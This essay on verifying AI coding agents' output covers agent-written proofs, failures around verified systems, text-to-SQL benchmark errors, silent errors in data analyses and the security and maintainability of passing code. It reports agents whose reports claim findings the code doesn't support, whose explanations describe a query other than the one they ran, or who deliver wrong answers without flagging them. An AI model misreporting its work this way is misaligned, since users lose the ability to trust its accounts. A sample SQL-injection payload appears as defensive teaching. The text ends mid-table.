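*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand. If agents can write the proofs, the main obstacle disappears. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost of the kind of assurance it describes has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. In June, Lean (2026) quoted Son Ho of Microsoft's SymCrypt team, which works on cryptographic code: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

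Proofs have also taken a lot of work to maintain, because a small change to a program can break many of them. The xv6 proof is about the compiled program, where changing one line of source code can move everything else. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the source, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

This evidence largely answers the objection that writing proofs takes too much human labour, at least for experts with a well-defined program, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the savings. The liblzma project had no comparison with people working alone. *SpecAgent* (2026) compares about 28 minutes of computation per program, costing less than a dollar, with five months of human work on one real parser that wasn't among the programs it timed. The people in the xv6 project were operating-system researchers who designed the proof framework themselves.

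Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to read the specification and notice what is missing, which is harder than checking what is there. Part of this review can be automated. Ma and colleagues tested whether a specification rejects faulty code. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But neither method can determine whether the shop applies its $50 limit before or after the discount.

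Verification is therefore most attractive where the specification is much shorter than the program and rarely changes. In *lean-zip*, a compression program that ten agents built and verified in Lean, one of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem takes a few lines to write, and compression programs have had this same purpose for decades, though a program that left every file unchanged could also satisfy it. A one-line ticket for a new feature doesn't come with such a specification, and writing one could take longer than reading the patch.

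### Where do verified systems fail?

A proof also assumes that everything around the verified program works as described. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They spent more than eight months looking for faults and found 16. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and eleven in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In one system, the shim layer assumed that a request over the network always arrives in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived.

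None of the 16 faults was in the verified protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for faults there. Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar result. In 2011, researchers used a tool called Csmith to test C compilers on random programs. According to kirancodes's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found faults in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

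Regehr later ran two million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. But GCC and Clang, which have no such proofs, also handled the second million without a detectable error, and GCC had failed on only one program in the first million. People had spent years using such tests to find and fix bugs in these two compilers, which had become almost as reliable as CompCert on this kind of test.

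The pattern holds for software that agents verify. kirancodes had an agent attack *lean-zip* with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive headers. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

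Verifying more of the system moves these edges outwards. By verifying the compiled xv6 kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich no longer had to trust the compiler. They still had to trust a formal description of the processor, and they found a bug in that description that let one processor accidentally restore a memory mapping another had just removed. Verifying more of the system partly answers the objection about the surrounding system, but there will always be an outermost layer that people can only test.

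Even the kernel of a proof assistant, the part that checks proofs, can be wrong. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of a case from July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof was invalid, but a bug in the kernel let it pass. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

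Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different fault, outside the kernel. Lean's logical definition of a text operation gave an empty result where the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof's list of axioms showed that it depended on compiled code, so anyone who receives a proof from an agent should inspect that list. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written kernel would also guard against kernel bugs.

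Faults in the interfaces around verified code are easier to look for than faults in a whole program. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, these interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers' tests of them could automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults. A team with a verified core should therefore keep its tests but concentrate them on incoming data, disk and network operations, and crash recovery.

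## How are database queries and data analyses checked?

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a shop's revenue. The shop's database has a table of orders and a table of payments. Order 1 came to $100, which the customer paid in instalments of $60 and $40, and order 2 came to $50. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.id;
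```

A *join* pairs each row of one table with every matching row of another. Order 1 matches two payments, so it appears twice in the joined table:

| Order | Order amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 |
| 1 | $100 | $40 |
| 2 | $50 | $50 |

The query adds up the order amounts and returns $250, but the shop's revenue is $150. There is no error message, because the query is valid SQL and the database ran it correctly.

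The mistake is easy to see with two orders, but with a million, $250 million looks as plausible as $150 million. A hasty fix can also hide the fault. Changing the first line to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` gives $150 here, but it counts equal amounts only once, so two $100 orders would total $100 instead of $200.

### Execution accuracy

*Text-to-SQL* systems turn questions in ordinary language into queries. The main benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, pair each question with a reference query that a person wrote. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's database, even if the two queries are written completely differently.

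Comparing the results of an agent's query with those of a correct query can miss an error if the database has no row that the two queries treat differently. Suppose the question is which students scored at least 90, and the agent's query selects scores above 90. If no student in the database scored exactly 90, both queries return the same students and the wrong one passes.

A false rejection can occur when a question has two reasonable readings. Suppose a shop wants to know its best-selling product. The reference query ranks products by units sold, and the agent's query ranks them by revenue. If the shop sold more pens than laptops but earned more from laptops, the agent's query fails the check, although many shop owners would accept its answer.

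*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) measured how often both errors occur. Three SQL experts judged a sample of 200 generated queries from BIRD, half of which matched the reference result. They considered 21 of the 100 matching queries wrong and 17 of the 100 others correct. The share of matching queries judged wrong, about one in five, is similar to what several audits found for patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

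BIRD's comparison also ignores repeated rows. If the question asked for a list of orders, a query that listed order 1 twice would pass, and anyone who added up the list would again get $250.

### Testing queries on several databases

One way to reduce false acceptances is to compare the queries on more than one database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built such databases with a method much like mutation testing. They made an average of 94 slightly altered copies of each reference query in Spider, for example by replacing "at least 34" with "above 34" or dropping a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept only those that exposed an altered query missed by the databases already selected. The generator included values from the reference query and values close to them, so some databases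 contained a person aged exactly 34.

Tests on the original databases missed 5% of the changed queries, while tests on the 1,000 random databases caught more than 99%. Some of the rest can't be caught because the change doesn't affect the query's results. For example, if every group has at least one row, selecting groups with more than one row is the same as selecting groups whose row count isn't one. The queries were altered mechanically, so the 5% doesn't show how often a wrong query from a real system would pass.

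*SynSQL* (2026) counts a query as correct only if its results also match the reference query's on a second, synthetic database, which lowers the execution accuracy of newer systems on BIRD by 6–9%.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Random databases can still miss a case where two queries give different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for such a case with a solver, a kind of program that much of formal verification also relies on. The tool represents the entries in the database as unknowns and translates both queries into logical formulas. The solver then looks for values that make the results differ. If one query selects scores above 90 and the other selects scores of at least 90, a single student with a score of 90 is enough. The tool runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm that their results differ.

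The search starts with one row per table and goes up to five. If the solver rules out a difference at each size, the queries agree on every database of up to five rows per table. No method can decide, for every pair of queries, whether they agree on databases of every size. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns that even with a solver, a search limited to small databases doesn't prove that queries agree on larger ones. In practice, though, small databases reveal most differences. Klopfenstein and colleagues found many more differences when they allowed two rows instead of one, but few more when they allowed more than three.

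The scores of ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points under this stricter check. CSC-SQL fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and from first place to third. The tool found a separating database in less than four seconds on average.

But most of these differences weren't caused by errors in the generated queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the newly rejected CSC-SQL queries and found that the generated query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference query was wrong. If the sample is representative, only about 3 of the 12.5 points that CSC-SQL lost were due to errors in its queries.

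One question, for example, was about patients with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The codes `-` and `+-` both mean the level isn't abnormal. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which looks as if it excludes both codes. But the database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this one.

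Some of the databases a solver finds could never occur in practice, such as one with a test score of −5. A later version, SpotIt+, lets users add constraints to rule these out. The original tool handled about 95% of the relevant pairs on BIRD but only 51–61% on part of Spider 2.0, where queries often use features the tool doesn't support, such as those for running totals.

### Language models as judges

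Searching for differences can reduce false acceptances, but it can't detect when a question has a second reasonable interpretation. Kim and colleagues therefore gave a language model the question, the database description, both queries and their results, and detailed criteria for judging them. On their 200 queries, the model's agreement with the experts was 87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 62 for execution accuracy.

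This success didn't carry over fully to newer queries. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 585 queries that pairs of experts had judged. Execution accuracy scored only 26 on the same scale, and *FLEX*, running OpenAI's o3, scored 57. One likely reason is that *FLEX* shows the judge the reference query, which can mislead the judge when the reference is wrong.

Pei and colleagues use two steps instead. When the results differ, a model first judges the generated query without seeing the reference. If it accepts the query, a second model examines the reference for evidence against that verdict, but it can also conclude that the reference is wrong or that both readings are fair. When the results match, only the second step runs, to catch coincidental matches. With o3 in both roles, the method scored 80.

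The choice of method can reverse a comparison between systems. These are results on BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of 500 questions:

| System | Execution accuracy | Accepted by *ROSE* |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, fine-tuned for the task | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5, without fine-tuning | 55.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 52.2% | 71.4% |

According to Pei and colleagues, fine-tuning raises a model's execution accuracy by bringing it closer to the style of the benchmark's reference queries. GPT-5 hasn't had this training, so it more often gives reasonable answers that differ from the reference.

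The 88.9% may not be accurate, because the judge and GPT-5 come from the same developer and may misread a question in the same way. Pei and colleagues also kept only queries on which both experts agreed, so their test leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge. Still, other evidence also suggests that standard methods reject too many correct queries. On 150 queries labelled by experts, most of the outside evaluation frameworks in *BADGER* (2026) rejected 42–46% of those the experts considered correct.

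### How many reference queries are wrong?

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the harder successor to Spider. An agent ran queries on each database to look for mistakes in the questions, their background notes and their reference queries. SQL experts then reviewed everything the agent had flagged and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

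Jin and colleagues found errors in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with a public reference query (62.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions. They audited a version of Spider 2.0-Snow from before its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, so its error rate may now be lower.

In more than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark, the annotators had misunderstood the data or the structure of the database. Like the shop agent's query, four of the Spider queries repeated rows in a join and didn't remove the duplicates. Another query gave latitude and longitude in the wrong order. One BIRD question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten.

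To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors and reran 16 open-source agents. The agents' positions changed by an average of five places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order.

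The small sample can't explain most of this, because the agents ranked much the same on the 100 uncorrected questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.85. But the corrections also made some questions clearer, so part of the rise in scores may come from easier questions rather than fairer marking.

Some agents had lost points for correct answers. CHESS had been marked wrong on five questions because the annotator forgot to remove duplicates from a count. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotator on two of those questions, and lost the points once the reference was corrected. Coding benchmarks also have unfair tests, but here an agent can gain points by repeating a mistake in the reference.

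### Silent errors in data analyses

A data analysis usually has more steps than a single query. An agent may have to find the right files, clean and combine them, choose a statistical method and write up the result. If it makes a mistake at any step, the later code can still run normally.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines how a data-science agent called DS-STAR fails, using 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR repeatedly checks its own plans and results, but 580 of its runs scored zero. In 405 of those, or 38% of all tasks, it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem.

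One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so it paired each entry in one list with all five in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, a join dropped a year because one table had no entry for it.

The most common mistakes were about scope, or which data the agent used. They affected 17.6% of the answers it delivered, compared with 12.4% for faulty transformations such as bad joins. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. A medical analysis might also select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. Reading the agent's explanation won't reveal the trial-account error, because the explanation describes the correct query instead of the one the agent ran.

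A wrong statistical choice can be just as hard to see. Suppose one customer spent $30 last month, another spent $60, and a third has no entry because they bought nothing. SQL's `AVG` function ignores missing values and returns $45, while dividing the total by all three customers gives $30. *VeriPIE* (2026) has a handwritten rule that flags a query that uses `AVG` when the question specified the other formula.

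*Leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into a predictive model's training. If some of the customers in the test data were also in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and its accuracy will look better than it would on new customers. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists wrongly applied splits between training and test data among agents' coding errors, along with wrong join keys and wrong grouping columns. It isn't clear how often agents cause leakage, and a suspiciously good result may be the only sign of it.

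The final report can also be wrong even when the code runs correctly. *DSAEval* (2026) describes agents whose reports contain findings that the executed code doesn't support.

### What helped on official statistics?

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A typical question asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The agent had to write a program that downloads the right figures and computes the answer, and it tried each question three times under each of four conditions:

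| What the agent had | Programs that ran | Exactly correct answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 65% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 33% |
| Also up to two retries, with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 23% |
| Also up to two retries, without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 21% |

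Giving the agent a description of the dataset reduced the number of attempts in which it selected the wrong data, such as the wrong age group, from 39 to 4. Most of the remaining wrong answers had the wrong unit or format.

Retries helped too, but telling the agent what had gone wrong made no difference to the number of correct answers. The experiment is small, so this feedback could still help or hurt by up to about 13 percentage points. The agent got a retry only when its program visibly failed, for example by crashing or printing output in an invalid format, so a program that ran but returned the wrong unemployment rate was never retried.

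Necula also measured how much an unclear request can distort such results. In an earlier version of the experiment, the instructions didn't specify how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to give units as codes or in words, but the grader accepted only one form. This lowered the score under the third condition by 23.4 points, although many of the rejected answers had the right figures.

### Checking without a reference answer

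Outside benchmarks, a user's new question has no reference query, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. An analyst can still check whether a result has properties that the right answer must have.

The number of rows is easy to check. The shop's join should produce one row per order, but it produces three rows for two orders. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent had to combine three files of hourly measurements that had no column headings. The program used the first measurements as headings, and the merged table became 260 times too long without any error message. A monitor caught this on a sample of 100 rows because it flags any table that grows more than fivefold. The monitor would have missed the shop's error, since the joined table is only one and a half times as long as the table of orders.

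Checking the *key*, the column that links the two tables, is more precise. This query lists every order with more than one payment:

```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*)
FROM payments
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

It returns order 1, which shows that the join will count that order twice. Counting the keys that have no match is also useful, because an ordinary join drops those rows. That count would have revealed the missing year in the task Yan and colleagues describe.

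The analyst can then reconcile the totals, which shows that the join raised the orders' total from $150 to $250. Monthly figures should add up to the annual figure, and both should agree with the shop's accounts. But a matching total doesn't show that the parts are right, because the total stays the same if the agent assigns a sale to the wrong region.

Yan and colleagues built several such checks into their own system, RADAR. It stops a merge if the agent hasn't specified how to pair the rows. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". It lists every value in the column first, because a preview of a few rows might not include the name. On the same 1,054 tasks and with the same language model, RADAR gave 289 silent wrong answers and DS-STAR gave 405.

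Faulty transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but scope errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. An automated check can detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but it can't determine from the data whether the analyst wanted trial accounts included. RADAR also searches the source files differently from DS-STAR, and tests with parts of the system switched off suggest that both the search and the checks contributed to the improvement.

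Catching mistakes of scope requires comparing the query with the question. In *PV-SQL* (2026), a language model does this with a checklist covering the filters, the joins, the order of the results and whether a count should include duplicates. An analyst who can read some SQL can use the same checklist.

Another option is to derive the answer more than once and compare the results. *VeriPIE* generates many candidate queries, groups those that return the same result and ranks the largest group first, but it cautions that agreement doesn't prove correctness. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when a coding agent misread a task, it wrote nearly the same wrong patch on every run. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also failed this way on many of the same tasks.

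A second derivation is more informative if it uses different data. Adding up the payments, without using the orders table, gives $60 + $40 + $50 = $150 and exposes the error. The two totals can also differ when both are correct. If a third customer has ordered goods for $70 but hasn't paid yet, the orders come to $220 and the payments to $150. The analyst then has to decide whether "revenue" includes unpaid orders.

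The analyst can also test the query on a tiny invented database. Klopfenstein and colleagues needed only a few rows to expose most differences between queries. A handful of well-chosen orders may therefore be enough, such as one paid in instalments, one unpaid and one refunded. The analyst can work out the right total by hand and see whether the agent's query returns it. If two agents have written different queries, a solver could find a small database on which the queries return different results.

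## Is passing code secure and easy to maintain?

A functional test shows that a program behaves correctly on an input somebody expected. It does not show whether the program is secure against inputs nobody intended, or how easy the code will be to change later.

Suppose the shop asks an agent for a function that finds a customer's orders by email address:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = f"SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'"
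    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

assert find_orders(db, "ann@example.com") == [(1,), (3,)]
assert find_orders(db, "nobody@example.com") == []
```

Both tests pass, and together they execute every line. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, which turns the query into this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is true for every row, so the visitor gets every order in the shop. This attack is called *SQL injection*, because text that should be data becomes part of the command. A safe version sends the address separately, and the database never reads it as SQL:

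```python
return db.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions give the same results on the two tests. A functional test might expose the fault by luck if it used an address like o'brien@example.com, because the apostrophe makes the unsafe query invalid and the function crashes. A security test runs the attack and checks that it returns no orders.

Some security flaws don't affect the output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to write Django's function for checking passwords. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately. Its answer was correct, but an attacker could measure the response times and work out which usernames exist.

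### How often is working code vulnerable?

The Django task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from Python projects. For each feature, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a change that had fixed a security hole, then removed the faulty feature from the version before the fix. The agent writes its own version of the feature from a description that leaves out the security risk. The functional tests pass on both the faulty and the repaired human-written code, but the security tests pass only on the repaired code.

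*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) turns each of 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks for an agent: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the codebase. Hidden security tests attack the running program. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing working and secure code on 25.1% of the 450 tasks. No model succeeded on all three tasks for more than about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

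BaxBench (2025) has 392 tasks, each to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. The tasks are based on 28 applications in various programming frameworks. BaxBench runs functional tests on each backend and then attacks it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites a published result in which 56.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's backends were both working and secure, and reran the 28 applications in one framework. Endor Labs, a security company, has tested newer agents on SusVibes.

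| Benchmark | Agent or model | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Farinha's rerun | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 61% | 35% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' rerun | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 23.5% | 73% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' rerun | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 20.1% | 67% |
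| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |

SusVibes and the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* contain only features that human programmers had already got wrong, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured the hardest of these. These figures therefore don't show that about 70% of agents' everyday code is vulnerable. On the other hand, a solution counts as secure if it withstands the attacks in the tests, so it may have other vulnerabilities.

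Writing working code more often seems to improve security only a little. The share of tasks for which GPT-5.5 writes working code is 26 percentage points higher in Cursor than in Codex, but the share for which the code is also secure is only 3 points higher. Wu, Ge and colleagues also found that secure solutions generally took about as many steps as vulnerable ones, so taking more steps doesn't by itself make the code safer.

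In one of their examples, Kimi K3 had to rewrite a Java service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 used the default YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program loads. It then wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and extended the checks to 33. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed both sets.

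### Which holes do agents leave?

Wu, Ge and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities by the kind of defence they need. Across all six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, such as checking that a position lies inside a list, produced code that was both working and secure. The rate was 23.9% for injection, 18.3% for access control, 0.7% for exposing private information, and 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to contact an address it shouldn't.

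A careful programmer checks a list position without being asked, but nobody can tell from the code alone who may see an order. Even the safe version of `find_orders` gives Ann's orders to anyone who types her address, unless another part of the program checks who is asking. Whether this is a security flaw depends on the shop's policy, which isn't in the request.

Agents also repeat mistakes from existing code. Security experts on the project read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often wrote the original code from memory, including its vulnerability. The models did at least as well on security when rebuilding a larger part of the codebase as when filling in a function, perhaps because the code around a missing function leads them to the same faulty design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how the security of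 surrounding code affects what agents add to it.

The six models avoided different vulnerabilities. At least one of them produced working and secure code on 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. Wu, Ge and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first would cover more vulnerabilities. But choosing among these six attempts could reach at most 44.0%, and only if the reviewer always recognised the working and secure one.

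### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated the tasks with one extra sentence, which asked for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Other experiments gave more specific help:

| Benchmark | Model | Added help | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sentence reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
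| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | One-sentence reminder | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One-sentence reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | Agent first lists likely weaknesses | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | The actual type of weakness | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| BaxBench, Farinha's rerun | Claude Opus 4.5 | The weaknesses that the tests check | 93% → 96% | 61% → 82% |
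| BaxBench, Farinha's rerun | Claude Opus 4.5 | Requirements from a security manual | 93% → 75% | 61% → 64% |

For most of the newer models, a security reminder is clearly worth adding. The gains on SusVibes are smaller partly because the agents there already had a general reminder in the original runs. Claude 4 Sonnet listed about seven likely types of weakness per task, but where its code worked and was insecure, the lists omitted 44% of the types actually present.

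The last row shows how a stricter program can lose points. Farinha gave the model requirements from his own manual, selected using only the text of each task. Six applications that had worked without these requirements failed with them. In four, the code was stricter than the test. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password `pass1`. Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. The remaining two of the six had real bugs, including a validator that rejected every valid expression.

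So part of the apparent loss of function comes from tests that reject reasonable work. The stricter code would still be a problem for a team if it locked out existing customers with short passwords. The experiment had only 28 tasks, and the increase from 17 to 18 working and secure applications could easily be chance. In two more runs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent, the number fell from 16 to 15 in one and from 18 to 16 in the other.

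Farinha argues that a model may score low on security either because it can't write the protection or because nobody asked for it. A one-sentence reminder about security had a large effect, which suggests that the second cause is common. But even with the reminder, scores for private information and server-side request forgery stayed near zero. A general request for security doesn't specify which data are private.

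Stating the policy in the ticket, for example "customers may see only their own orders", should therefore help. It also allows an ordinary test in which Ann logs in and asks for Bob's orders.

### What do scanners and fuzzers add?

A *security scanner* searches a program for dangerous patterns, usually without running it. Some scanners trace a value from where a user enters it to where the program uses it. Such a tool should flag the first version of `find_orders`, because the visitor's text ends up inside the SQL command. It might also flag a query that inserts a column name from a fixed list, even though no visitor can change that list. It would probably accept the safe version without checking who may see the orders, because a missing policy doesn't form a recognisable pattern.

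The reliability of a warning, like that of a pass, depends on how common faults are. If a scanner flags 60% of vulnerable functions and 5% of safe ones, 89% of its warnings are false alarms when one function in 100 is vulnerable, and 43% when one in ten is. A scanner that is tiresome to use on mature code may therefore be well worth running on an agent's new login page if faults are more common there.

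Checks that read the code instead of running it are also easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. Wu, Ge and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, CVE-Factory, but had to rewrite its tests because many of them searched the source text, and some accepted a vulnerable program if someone added the right comments. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of each human fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the tests still rejected it. A team can test its own scanner rules the same way.

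A *fuzzer* runs a program on many random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. It would soon pass `find_orders` an apostrophe and trigger a database error. But if the agent had written the function to return an empty list after any error, the fuzzer would see no crash, and the injection would still work. Fuzzers are most useful for memory errors, like the one that kirancodes's agent found in Lean's runtime. They can't detect that an ordinary-looking page contains another customer's address unless someone supplies a rule for what each customer may see.

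Tests that replay an attack avoid many of the scanner's false alarms, because a successful attack is hard to dispute. But they miss attacks that nobody has written, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the program is safe. In Farinha's rerun, the security tests couldn't be completed on 10 of the 28 applications built with the manual's requirements, compared with 5 of the original applications. The stricter programs had often refused an input that the attack needed to start, so those ten shouldn't be recorded as secure.

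### Why don't tests show whether code is easy to change?

Suppose the shop adds express delivery, which costs $15 but is also free for orders above $50. The agent copies the `shipping` function, names the copy `express_shipping` and changes the fee from 5 to 15. All the tests pass. A year later the shop raises the limit to $60, and a programmer updates `shipping` without knowing about `express_shipping`. Express orders between $50 and $60 still ship free, and the shop loses $15 on each.

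The duplicate did no harm on the day the agent wrote it. To measure its cost, someone has to change the program later.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents do this with their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The agent then has to extend the tool to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, make automatic corrections, and finally handle three more languages. At each stage, a new session of the agent gets the next specification and the existing code, but not the earlier conversation. Each stage's hidden tests include all those from previous stages.

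None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is harsh because one early mistake can make every later stage fail. The figure rises to 28.1% when only the tests for the current stage count, and to 66.8% when only the explicitly requested main features count.

Between the first and last stages, the average cost per stage more than doubled, and the share of stages with all main features working fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Bad early design is one plausible reason, but later stages may also be harder, and any program takes more effort to read as it grows. One could separate these effects by giving some agents a well-designed version written by humans at a late stage and comparing their results with the other agents'.

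Newer models haven't improved much on this benchmark. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of the stages, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 passes 13.3%.

### What happens in real projects?

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with projects that didn't. Its statistical model follows the projects over time and adjusts for changes in their size and speed of development. On average, code in the projects that adopted Cursor was 9% more complex than code in comparable projects without it.

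In the same model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on the number of static analysis warnings, and faster development didn't significantly raise either complexity or warnings. Both depended mainly on the size of the codebase.

Complexity and warnings slowed later development. According to the model, complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel the speed gained from Cursor. The 9% increase is far below that, but it is measured at a given project size, so a project that also grows faster because of Cursor will accumulate more complexity and more warnings. The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, and they may have differed in ways the model doesn't capture.

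### Can a score for code quality serve as a check?

Orlanski and colleagues calculated two scores after every stage. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a loop that does the work of a built-in function. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple `if` or loop. Each function gets a weight:

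weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

Agents' programs had an average verbosity of 0.44 and an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and over the histories of 53% of the human projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one helper function would have been enough.

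The comparison has weaknesses. Orlanski and colleagues based the list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written, so it may miss bad habits that are more common among people. The agents wrote small new programs, while many of the human projects were large and mature. A benchmark stage may also involve much more or less work than the interval between two sampled versions of a human project, so the rates of decline are hard to compare.

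It is also uncertain whether a better score makes code easier to extend. The researchers tested a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with all tests passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
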